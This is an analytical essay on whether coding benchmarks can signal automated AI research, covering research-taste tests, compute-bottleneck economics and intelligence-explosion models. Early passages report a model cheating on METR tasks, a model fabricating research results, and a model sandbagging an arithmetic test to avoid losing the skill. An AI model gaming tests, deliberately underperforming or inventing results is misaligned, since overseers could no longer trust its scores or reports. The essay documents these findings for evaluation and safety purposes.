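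METR looks for cheating with keyword searches, AI reviewers and people who read the suspicious runs. In June, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its standard setup. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR normally counts cheating as failure. Scored that way, the model's horizon was about 11.3 hours, close to that of Claude Opus 4.6. Counting cheating as success raised the horizon above 270 hours, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*.

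Taken literally, the two figures are about a year and a half of progress apart, but the higher one is far outside the range METR can measure. The lower one may be too low, because the model could probably have solved some of the tasks honestly if it had not found a shortcut. A cautious developer can't assume that a model that cheated on a task was unable to do it. METR adds that the wording of its instructions may affect how often a model cheats, so two testers could get different scores from the same model.

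Cheating matters even more in research than in coding, because a broken program usually fails sooner or later, while an invented experimental result can look real until somebody repeats the experiment. R&D World reports that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 acknowledged cases of the model fabricating research results.

A model could also score below its ability on purpose. In 2024 the safety group Apollo Research gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an arithmetic test after it had read that a score above 50% would lead to the removal of its arithmetic skills. Its accuracy fell from 99% to about a third. The setup was artificial and the model is old, but a capability threshold creates a similar incentive because a high score brings restrictions. A model that recognises a test can deliberately do badly on it while working normally elsewhere.

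Coding ability is much harder for a model to hide in tests than an ability the company rarely uses, such as knowledge of how to make a pathogen. A company that uses a model for most of its programming can compare the model's test scores with its daily work. It would soon notice if the model failed eight-hour tasks in the test but completed them for the company's engineers.

### Is coding still easier to measure than research?

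By February 2026, Anthropic's software tasks had become too easy to show that a model was below its AI research threshold, so the company had to rely on more subjective evidence. METR notes that the evidence for Mythos Preview included a survey in which 4 of 18 people thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the tools around it. It is hard to know how a company should act on that result, because the four may have been the best informed or the most inclined to overestimate the model, and further analysis won't show which.

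Outside evaluators now test more than coding. METR (2026) had ten working days with Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September, and chose five tasks to judge whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research. One was a version of the NanoGPT contest with a limited budget, and another tested the model's reasoning about conceptual arguments. The time limit made it hard to include tasks that take experts weeks to mark.

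In November, Kinniment and colleagues updated METR's measurements with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of the new tasks, Newsroom America reports, models designed tests of AI ability and METR's researchers graded them. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, but they rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Each grade depends on an expert's opinion, and experts may agree that a design is bad but disagree about how bad.

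Coding is still easier to measure than the choice of a research problem. METR can usually test a model's coding in one or two weeks, with about a thousand runs that a computer scores and people check for cheating. Nobody can yet test the choice of a research problem this way. But coding's advantage is largest for tasks of up to about a day, which the best models can already often do. A developer can find out with some confidence whether a new model can handle eight-hour programming tasks, but it can't reliably tell a model that can handle 50-hour tasks from one that can handle 150-hour tasks. Any new trigger would have to be somewhere in that range or above it.

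There is also reason to expect this to continue. Code can be marked automatically, which makes it easy to train on as well as to test, so coding scores tend to rise early, as a warning sign should. They also tend to reach the top of each test early, so a developer that wants to keep using them has to build the next test before it is needed.

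## Research taste and experiment design as missing abilities

In most coding tests, somebody has already decided what to build. An AI company also has to decide which ideas are worth its computing power and whether to believe the results. A model could write excellent code but choose poor problems, run uninformative experiments and misread the results. It would then reach a coding threshold, and its developer would have to strengthen safeguards against automated research that the model couldn't do.

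This objection claims that research taste is a different ability from coding and that it arrives much later. The evidence from 2026 supports the first claim but casts doubt on the second.

### Choosing, designing and interpreting

The team with the new training method needs taste to choose a problem, design an experiment and interpret the result. It can fail at any of these even if its code has no bugs and passes every test. The filter might work as intended but save so little that the team should have spent the month on something else. The team might compare its filtered run with an old run that used a different learning rate, and be unable to tell which change made the difference. Or it might run a fair comparison and believe the 6% saving is real, although two identical runs often differ by that much.

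*TastyBench*, a forum post from December 2025, distinguishes strategic taste, which is choosing a problem to work on, from tactical taste, which is choosing how to approach it. Designing and interpreting experiments mostly require tactical taste. Researchers have made much more progress in measuring tactical taste than strategic taste.

Research taste and experiment design both save computing power. Suppose one in twelve of a team's ideas would work, and its cluster can run twelve projects a month. The team then gets about one success a month. If better judgement raised the share of projects that work to one in six, it would get about two, the same gain as from doubling the cluster.

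Two researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues thought validation, or telling good ideas from bad, was harder than having ideas. A PhD student in the same study said it might stay hard because most research ideas are mediocre, a few are extremely valuable, and even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell them apart in advance. The student added that models tend to learn what is typical of their training data, so they are most likely to miss the rare exceptions.

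A researcher at an AI company argued that once a model can validate its own answers by ranking them, the shortage of human time "will drop out" as a limit on progress. A professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, because a model could search through an enormous number of possible settings and keep whatever helped. Such search can replace taste when ideas are easy to try and results are easy to score. The professor's view was unusual among academics, who more often expected to need conceptual breakthroughs. These interviews all took place before the fastest recent gains.

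### Agents that finished the engineering but not the research

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct support for the objection. The study gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent worked on one question, with six days, $3,000 of model credit, and access to chips and the open web. The researchers who had written the papers then graded what the agents wrote.

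The agents did all the engineering. They repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced two finished papers. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction about the engineering had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents showed poor research judgement. One planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. Both started with reasonable, ambitious hypotheses, similar to those the human authors had tried first, but tested them on small or hand-picked datasets and gave up when the tests failed. Because they always began with their boldest idea, giving up too early pushed them towards their weakest one. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments.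 Both finished with more than half of their model credit unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. But two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions their own way. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading AI companies is open-ended research and how much is raising a known score. If most of it is raising known scores, as Clark's account of routine fixes suggests, an agent that fails at NeurIPS papers could still speed up an AI company a good deal.

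### TasteVal: testing experiment design without the coding

The agents in that study did both the coding and the research, so it doesn't measure how their taste compared with an expert's. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) measured this by splitting the work between two models. The model being tested, called the Researcher, describes experiments in words and never writes or runs the code. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, runs each experiment and reports the numbers without interpreting them. Other models check that the Researcher's descriptions leave no research decisions to the Coder, and that the Coder's reports contain no research advice.

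The eight tasks cover subjects such as selecting training data, training small language models and making models resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep them secret so that models can't learn the answers, but they published an unused example. In it, the Researcher has to choose 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages, so that the resulting model predicts text well in all nine. German has 1.2 billion tokens in the pool and Zulu only 12 million, yet each counts equally towards the score. The Researcher therefore has to decide how often to repeat the Zulu text and how strictly to filter the German.

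Each run allows 40 hours of computing on one H100, a widely used AI chip, and 120 hours in total. Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models, with six runs per task. They recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, who directed the same Coder within the same limits. The expert baseline for each task is the best human attempt. The experts couldn't use AI to design or interpret experiments, so the results don't show how a model compares with an expert who has AI help.

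The main measure is the compute multiplier, which is the computing time the expert baseline needs to reach a given score divided by the time the model needs to reach it. If the expert reaches a final score after 40 hours and a model reaches it after 20, the model's multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If another model uses all 40 hours to reach a score the expert had after 10, its multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. A multiplier of 2 means the model needs half the time on the same chip. This doesn't imply that it could reach the score in the same time as the expert with half as many chips, because experiments run one after another can build on each other's results.

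The table shows some of the results. In the last column, 0 is the score of a deliberately weak solution and 1 is the expert's final score.

| Model | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01–0.08 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.12 | 0.05–0.24 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.16–0.54 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 | 1.01 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.29 | 0.69–2.33 | 1.11 |
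| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77–3.02 | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 | 1.14 |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in the standard set-up whose whole interval lies above 1. Its average run cost $282, while an expert's cost $9,123. The intervals are wide because a model's multiplier varies greatly from task to task, so Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any single figure.

Until December 2025, the best models' multiplier doubled about every 14 months, a rate of 1.8-fold a year. Since then it has doubled every 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0), a rate of 16-fold a year. Newer models also keep finding improvements for longer: 43% of Claude Fable 5.1's runs improved after the first 30 hours of computing, compared with 21% of GPT-5's.

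Final scores have not accelerated in the same way. They have doubled about every 14.6 months over the whole period, and Opus 5.5 ended only 14% above the expert baseline. A small lead in score can produce a large multiplier. Suppose, hypothetically, that an expert's score climbs to 0.9 in the first 15 hours and then rises slowly to 1 over the remaining 25. A model that is 10% better at every point would reach 1 after about 17 hours instead of 40, for a multiplier of 2.3. The three-month doubling may therefore be good evidence of how quickly models reach an expert's result but much weaker evidence of how far they can go beyond it. A company short of computing power would still value the speed.

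### What TasteVal leaves out

TasteVal gives the Researcher a reliable score for each submission, usually in under ten minutes. AI companies often have to build their own measure of progress and find out much later that it was a poor one. To see how much this difference matters, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule for four of the tasks. On those tasks, Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06.

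With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts never attempted the hidden version, and their results might have fallen too. If the halving is real, it equals about three months of progress at the recent rate. Both models lost a similar proportion, so the results give no sign that taste improves more slowly when feedback is poor. A test in which nobody could check the answer for a year might give a different result.

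Because TasteVal runs everything on one chip, it doesn't test whether a Researcher can judge how results will scale, which is another hard part of the job. The training-method team, for example, can't easily tell from a small model whether its saving will hold in a model a hundred times larger. TasteVal also gives every Researcher a problem to work on, so it doesn't measure strategic taste at all.

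Within tactical taste, models seem weaker at interpreting results than at proposing experiments. In the runs that Jaffe and Sherburn read, the strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any single gain smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. Models are also improving only gradually at predicting an experiment's score before running it. They have closed about half the gap between a simple guess, such as repeating the last score, and the best prediction that random variation allows. On the current trend, they would close 90% of it in late 2030.

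Some features of the test put the models at a disadvantage. Matching the experts' budgets would let each model spend about 30 times as much, and extra thinking seems to help. Opus 5 had a multiplier of 0.58 at low reasoning effort and 1.29 at the maximum, so a developer that tested it only at the low setting would have badly underestimated it. The split between Researcher and Coder made little difference, as Opus 4.8 did about as well when it wrote its own code.

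Opus 5 roughly matched the best experts on TasteVal, yet Anthropic judged it "not close to substituting" for the company's research scientists and engineers. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that judgement, since the ability to replace its research staff is one of the conditions for its automated research threshold. But the two findings are compatible, because TasteVal leaves out much of a researcher's job. A person who could only design excellent experiments for problems that somebody else had chosen, defined and supplied with a scoring rule would be a valuable colleague, but couldn't replace the research staff.

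### Can models choose what to work on?

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) reports that when METR assessed how four leading AI companies used agents, it saw no sign that people had handed over decisions about research priorities or budgets to them. Kanke tested models on a smaller version of these decisions. Six models read seven recent papers on language models, proposed five small experiments at a time, predicted the outcomes and ranked the experiments by how worth pursuing they were. Other models then ran every experiment, whatever its rank.

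AI judges considered 194 of 415 proposals sound, valuable and new. Of those, 73 also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol supplied most of the non-obvious proposals. The models were less good at choosing among their own ideas. Their top choice matched the judges' favourite more often than a random pick would, but Kanke found no evidence that it was better than taking the first experiment the model had written. This fits the view of the two interviewees who considered validation harder than producing ideas.

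Models also do worse than people at comparing whole research proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better and compared their answers with experienced researchers' preferences. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, while another human researcher would agree on an estimated 77%. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did little better than chance. Each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the test can't rank the models reliably.

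The human baseline is also uncertain. Before researchers discussed the proposals, their estimated agreement was only 53%. Baig and colleagues raised it by adding a discussion and keeping only the pairs on which researchers felt confident and gave clearly different scores. The 77% therefore applies to relatively easy choices. On harder ones, there may be no settled expert opinion for a model to match.

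Researchers have tried several other ways to score this kind of judgement, and each has its own weakness:

- *TastyBench* had models predict which papers would gain citations fastest. They did badly, but its authors suspect that citations are a poor measure of good research.
- *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) found that models often consistently prefer directions that a paper's authors did not recommend. The authors could be wrong, so this shows a difference in taste more clearly than a lack of it.
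- Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SoundnessBench*, used 1,099 proposals reconstructed from conference submissions to test whether models can spot unsound methods. Kanke summarises the result as a strong bias towards approval. The labels come from conference reviewers, who often disagree.
- *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested 14 models on choices that arise partway through a project. Average accuracy was about 51% on both kinds of research choice, but 58% on one kind of engineering choice and 36% on another. Engineering needs judgement as well, and it isn't always the easier kind.

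Two further studies point to different weaknesses in models. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals with what human researchers went on to do. The proposals matched human papers far more often on problems and motivations than on concrete methods. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) let agents pick their own questions. AI reviewers rated the resulting papers low on novelty, and the study concluded that choosing questions that matter needs the most work. Both findings could be right, because naming a problem that many people are working on is easier than finding an important one that they have missed.

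Together, these tests suggest that models still lag behind people in strategic taste, but they can't show by how much or how quickly the gap is closing. Kanke gives one reason to be cautious about any test that scores ideas on paper. In an earlier study, experts rated AI ideas as more novel than human ones, but the advantage disappeared once researchers carried the ideas out.

### Shallow and deep improvements

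Even with poor strategic taste, an agent could speed up research if enough useful improvements are easy to find. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare the possible improvements to an algorithm with apples on a tree. People can reach all of them. An agent picks faster and more cheaply but only reaches the lower branches. The share of apples left is

*λ*e^(−*r*_H*x*_H − *r*_A*x*_A) + (1 − *λ*)e^(−*r*_H*x*_H)

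where *λ* is the share within the agent's reach, *x*_H and *x*_A are spending on people and agents, and *r*_H and *r*_A are the rates at which they find apples. Spending on agents appears only in the first term, so it can never reduce the second.

Suppose there are 100 possible improvements, half of them within the agent's reach, and people find half of whatever remains each year. Without the agent, 50 are left after one year and 25 after two. If the agent first finds the 50 it can reach, people get down to 25 after one year. The agent saves the company a year, but only once, because people's yearly rate stays the same. A better model can find improvements the first one couldn't, which produces another jump. If new models arrive every few months, the jumps could look like smooth acceleration from outside. They could also sustain themselves, provided each generation improves the next by more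 than the previous generation improved it.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model quickly, has produced both kinds of improvement. Muon, an optimiser that people invented there, required original mathematical work and cut training time by 21%. Cunningham and Shetty class the AI contributions up to that spring as shallow. One replaced slow loops with faster library calls and saved about 1.2%, and another merged two operations on the chip and saved about 0.9%.

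Large gains don't always require deep work, though. Contestants gained 30% by adopting FlexAttention, a ready-made library, which was more than they gained from Muon. But somebody had to write the library first. Shallow work can therefore produce large gains for as long as other people or models keep supplying deep ideas to borrow.

Shallow search also works best when each attempt takes little time and computing power. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for about two days on the code for training a small model. It tried around 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut training time by roughly 11%. Each attempt took about five minutes on one chip, so a success rate below 3% didn't matter. A company couldn't work this way if every attempt took a week on thousands of chips. Cunningham and Shetty therefore expect agents to be less useful for pre-training, the long main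 training run, than for improving the prompts and tools around a finished model.

To look for deep ideas in TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn had a model sort 540 submissions by 18 models into four classes: tuning a known recipe, combining known parts, modifying a part, and inventing a new one. None counted as an invention, nor did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs. But the human submissions included no inventions either; 20% tuned a known recipe, 72% combined known parts and 8% modified one. The result doesn't show that models are less inventive than experts, because a task limited to forty hours on one chip may not need or reward invention.

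Modified methods were also rare among the models until GPT-5.6 Sol, making up no more than one in 30 submissions from any earlier model. The change suggests that models are starting to move beyond the easiest ideas. The insights that OpenAI's staff credit to their coding agent may be another sign of this, though the staff haven't said how deep those insights were.

### How long taste could hold automation back

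In the AI Futures Project's model, the rate at which research taste improves largely determines how quickly AI advances once coding is fully automated. Until recently, the forecasters had to set this rate by judgement. In August, Kokotajlo assumed that taste doubles with about every 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general AI ability. TasteVal implies a doubling every 4.6 points.

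When Jaffe and Sherburn replaced his figure in the model with theirs, the share of simulations in which better taste alone keeps accelerating research rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the recent trend continues, that results from one chip carry over to a company's whole research programme, and that models improve at choosing problems as fast as they improve at designing experiments. The last assumption is the weakest, because TasteVal contains no evidence about choosing problems. The group has also moved its own forecasts earlier since August, so the direction of the change is more informative than the dates.

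In a second calculation, Jaffe and Sherburn used an economic model to ask when progress in algorithms could sustain itself. If AI directed every experiment and no research money went to people, progress could sustain itself under most of the assumptions they considered. If a third of research spending still went to people, it could do so only under the more optimistic assumptions, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of the budget. Strategic taste could therefore still seriously limit progress even if models become far better than people at designing experiments.

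A coding score is a poor measure of research taste. Opus 4.5 could fix 81% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified when its TasteVal multiplier was 0.12, so a threshold set at that level of coding would have applied to a model with about an eighth of an expert's skill at designing experiments.

The two abilities tend to rise together as models improve, but the relationship changed in December 2025. Before then, a 10-point gain on the Epoch index went with a 1.6-fold rise in the TasteVal multiplier. Since then, the same gain has gone with a 4.5-fold rise. A developer that used the old relationship to estimate taste from other scores would have underestimated it within months.

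The speed of that change also undermines the
argument for waiting because models lack taste. When Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, a developer could fairly have said that models that coded well were still poor researchers. Ten months later, Opus 5.5 matched the best human experts' results on TasteVal's tasks using less than half the computing time. Those ten months are less than half the time that Clymer and colleagues think most of their safeguards need.

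## Computing power for experiments as a limit

If models keep gaining research taste as fast as they did in 2026, a company using them will have plenty of good code and ideas, but it will still have to find out which ideas work. Even experts often can't tell whether a change will help until they train a model with it, and that takes chips. The training-method team ran into this limit early. With fast enough AI, its staff could prepare twenty-five projects a month, but its share of the cluster could run only twelve, so faster coding mostly left more projects waiting to run.

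Experiment compute is the computing power used to test ideas, excluding the final training run. If a shortage of it keeps whole companies from speeding up their research, a coding threshold would impose costly safeguards against a speed-up that can't happen. Whether it does depends on how well extra research labour can make up for the shortage.

### Labour and chips in one formula

Economists describe such cases with a production function, a formula for how much output a given mix of inputs produces. Here the inputs are research labour *L* and experiment compute *C*, each measured as a multiple of today's amount. The output is the speed of software progress, meaning progress in algorithms, data and training methods.

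An input's share measures how much a small increase in that input speeds up software progress. Ryan Greenblatt suggests shares of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research. At those shares, 10% more labour speeds up progress by about 5%, and 10% more compute by about 4%.

For large changes the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, matters too. It measures how easily one input can replace the other, and a company's spending gives it away. If researchers become 10% more expensive relative to chips, a company raises its chips per researcher by about 5% at an elasticity of 0.5 and by about 20% at an elasticity of 2. The full formula is

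speed = (0.55*L*^*ρ* + 0.45*C*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

Suppose AI multiplies research labour by 10 while the chips stay fixed, so *L* = 10 and *C* = 1. At an elasticity of exactly 1, the formula becomes *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45, and software progress is 10^0.55, or about 3.5, times as fast. At an elasticity of 0.5, *ρ* is −1 and the sum in the brackets is 0.55/10 + 0.45/1 = 0.505, so progress is 1/0.505, or about 2, times as fast. Adding more labour shrinks the first term towards zero, so the multiplier can never exceed 1/0.45, or about 2.2.

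| Elasticity | Labour ×10 | Labour ×100 | Unlimited labour | Labour ×10 and compute ×3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 4.9 |
| 0.8 | 3.0 | 6.6 | 24 | 5.6 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 13 | no ceiling | 5.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 35 | no ceiling | 6.3 |

Any elasticity below 1 implies a ceiling, though at 0.8 the ceiling is so high that a company might not notice it for years. In the last column, the values are nearly the same for elasticities from 0.5 to 2. The elasticity matters a great deal if a company can't get more chips, and much less if it can triple the number it has.

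Greenblatt uses only an elasticity of 1, which he considers reasonable as long as neither input grows more than about thirtyfold. He is less sure of the shares, and finds both 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible for labour. A tenfold rise in labour would speed up software progress by a factor of 5 if the share is 0.7, and by a factor of 2 if it is 0.3. An *L* of 10 means that AI helps a company as much as if all its employees, without AI, worked ten times as fast. Ten times as many employees working in parallel would help much less, so a company that doubles its number of agents does not double *L*.

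Software is only part of AI progress. Greenblatt attributes about a third of that progress to larger training runs, which faster research doesn't affect. Doubling the overall pace would therefore require software progress to go 2.5 times faster, which takes about 5.3 times the labour. He understands the AI Futures Project's model to require about 8 times. In April, Anthropic put the requirement at roughly ten times the uplift it was then observing. Its staff estimated that uplift at fourfold, which implies a requirement of about 40 times. The danger looks much further away if the requirement is 40 than if it is 5, and Greenblatt asked Anthropic to publish its reasoning.

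With an elasticity of 0.5 and fixed chips, the software ceiling of 2.2 allows at most a 1.8-fold overall speed-up, so the overall pace could not double. Under those assumptions, even unlimited coding ability would not trigger the acceleration part of Anthropic's threshold.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher who notes that some colleagues disagree with him, estimates how much producing more code increases research labour. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and now produce eight times as much code, their total output rises by a factor of about 8^0.5, or 2.8. Under Greenblatt's formula, that gives a 1.8-fold speed-up in software progress and a 1.5-fold speed-up overall. Kwa adds that AI code may be wordier. If it takes 1.8 times as many lines to do the same job, his estimate of the labour uplift falls to around 2.

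### What four companies' spending shows

The cleanest way to measure the elasticity would be to give some research teams extra staff and others extra chips, then compare their progress, but that would be expensive. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used price changes instead. Computing became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay between 2014 and 2024, so if chips and researchers can easily replace each other, companies should have shifted heavily towards chips. Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of headcount, pay, chip rental prices and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and measured how research compute per employee responded to the change in relative prices.

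The first specification uses raw computing power as the input and gives an elasticity of substitution between labour and compute of 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. The second uses the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning tests close in size to the company's largest training run, and gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At an elasticity of zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

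A hypothetical company shows how the same records can support both answers. Over some years, the price of computing falls to a tenth while pay stays the same, and the company's research compute per employee rises 400-fold. Measured in raw compute, the company has shifted heavily towards the input that became cheaper, with an elasticity of 2.6. But its largest training run has also grown 400-fold, so each near-frontier experiment costs 40 times as much as before. The company still runs as many of these experiments per employee despite the higher price, so the elasticity measured in experiments is zero.

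The choice between the two estimates depends on whether researchers need near-frontier experiments, which can't be determined from the spending records. The records are also incomplete. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, so they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong". A later estimate from Epoch AI put 90% of OpenAI's 2024 research and development compute into experiments and 10% into final training runs. An error of that size would matter little if it were the same every year, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it was.

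The first estimate is also unreliable, since it fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing differently. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, although only the lower estimate implies a ceiling on speed. In practice they are nearly right, because with Greenblatt's shares an elasticity of 0.89 puts the ceiling at several hundred times today's speed, and ten times as much labour still brings a speed-up of about 3.3. The difference between 0.89 and zero matters far more than the difference between 2.58 and 0.89.

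In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), including Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive. As a cheap substitute for an experiment, they suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers might not help much, because few managers can guess precisely enough. With Greenblatt's shares, doubling the researchers speeds up software progress by 38% at an elasticity of 0.5, 46% at 1 and 51% at 2. Asking about ten times the researchers would separate the cases better, but no manager has experience of such an increase.

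### Chips that run the researchers

Chips could also run short because automated researchers need them to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the October 2026 paper whose formula gave the training team its ceiling, describes this second kind of shortage. It models when AI research could keep accelerating with a fixed number of people and chips, but its "compute" includes only the chips that run AI researchers. Because it leaves out compute for experiments, it can't show whether waiting for experiments would stop an intelligence explosion.

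The model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research AI does per unit of compute on those tasks. Suppose a company can run 1,000 AI researchers, who handle half of its tasks. A new AI model that can handle three-quarters of the tasks, but needs as much compute to run, lets people concentrate on the remaining quarter. This helps only once, because the company still has 1,000 AI researchers, now spread over more work, while new ideas get harder to find. If the new AI model instead needs a tenth of the compute but can do no new tasks, the company can run 10,000 AI researchers, but they have to wait for people to finish the other half. Acceleration can sustain itself only if both capability and efficiency improve fast enough.

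The paper estimates one return for capability and one for efficiency. Like Forethought's *r*, each has to exceed 1 for progress to accelerate. The central estimate for capability is 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22. For efficiency it is 1.07, with an interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of simulations, but the author warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. The return for efficiency was the lower of the two in 80% of simulations.

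This matters for a coding threshold because the capability estimate comes from METR's time horizons, which mostly measure software tasks. The model treats each doubling of the horizon as automating about 60% of the research work that people still do. Coding ability therefore raises the capability estimate, which already looks high enough. The larger unknown is how fast AI is getting cheaper to run at a given level of performance, and knowing that alone would remove 45% of the uncertainty about an explosion. Capability may be lower than it looks, though, because the model assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon. Agents that succeed at 79% of one kind of engineering task and 25% of another clearly don't fit that assumption.

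Cunningham and colleagues get a less alarming result from a simpler calculation that also holds compute fixed. Acceleration would sustain itself only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by 15%. The index rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Even if Anthropic's staff became four times as productive over that period, which Cunningham and colleagues doubt, the gain would be 9% per point. They expect the gain per point to be rising.

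Neither calculation accounts for agents and experiments competing for the same chips. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months, though it did not give the starting point. Suppose a company moves a fifth of its experiment compute to agents and gets ten times the labour. At an elasticity of 1, software progress speeds up by a factor of 3.2 instead of 3.5. At 0.5, it speeds up by a factor of only 1.6 instead of 2, because experiment compute was already scarce and the company now has less of it.

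### Getting more from each chip

Tom Davidson of Forethought set out in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) the main replies to the argument that computing power for experiments will limit software progress. Economists' estimates of the elasticity of substitution between labour and equipment in other parts of the economy range from about 0.45 to 0.87. If labour and equipment have equal shares, those estimates would cap software progress at between 2 and 100 times its current speed. Davidson thinks a cap below 10 times is implausible and doubts that it would be below 30, because AI researchers can reduce their need for equipment in ways that factories cannot.

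One way around this limit is to run smaller experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size predicts the full-size result, the chips for one full-size test can run a thousand small ones. A manufacturer can't test a new production line this way. AI researchers already run small experiments, though, so the approach will speed up research further only if AI gets better than people are now at predicting large results from small tests.

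Researchers can also choose their experiments better and stop hopeless ones early. For the training team, raising the share of successful projects from one in twelve to one in six helped as much as adding a second cluster. Economists' estimates leave out this gain because they come from cases where firms hired more workers. Davidson expects AI workers to become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

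If a new algorithm halves the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability with the same chips. But it will probably also use the algorithm to train a more capable flagship model on all the chips it can get. An experiment at a hundredth of the flagship's size then takes as many chips as before, so researchers who need tests near the frontier can't run any more of them.

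Davidson answers that the number of near-frontier experiments the world's chips can support has fallen over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips. If such experiments were essential, progress should have slowed, and it didn't. A commenter on his post replied that companies may have kept running fairly large tests all along. A company that uses half as much computing power for tests as for its main run can do 500 tests at a thousandth of the main run's size, however large that run is. They disagree about how companies divided their chips, and neither had the data.

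Davidson concludes that a shortage of compute probably wouldn't stop an explosion in its early stages but could well stop it after progress of several orders of magnitude. He gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could achieve the equivalent of 100,000 times more training compute in under a year. He also concedes that time may be a limit even when there are enough chips. If each experiment depends on the result of the last, a company can't finish a year's worth in a week by running them in parallel.

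The simplest reply is that companies keep buying chips. OpenAI says its computing capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, roughly threefold a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues from Anthropic's building plans that money is unlikely to be the first limit on this growth. Chip supply might be the first limit, since the largest developers can outgrow the world's chip production only until they hold most of it, as Epoch AI points out elsewhere. Fortune (2026) reported a record number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI for August, so there is little sign so far that its researchers are running out of chips. But the count doesn't show how large the experiments were, and a company short of chips might well run many small ones.

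Growing compute budgets also speed up AI progress less than they seem to. Compute was already growing about threefold a year when progress was steady, so part of that growth only makes up for ideas getting harder to find. IFP thinks full automation of AI research might only keep the current trend going.

### Gains that show only at large scale

Small experiments are a good substitute for large ones only if they give the right answer. A 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, summarised in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, retrained older model designs with and without particular improvements. The study could account for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Improvements whose benefit grows with the size of the training run contributed a factor of 2,700, and everything else contributed a factor of about 2.6. Cunningham and colleagues give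 the same researchers' yearly rates as 1.5-fold for small models and 2.5-fold at the frontier, which compound over five years to about 8-fold and 98-fold.

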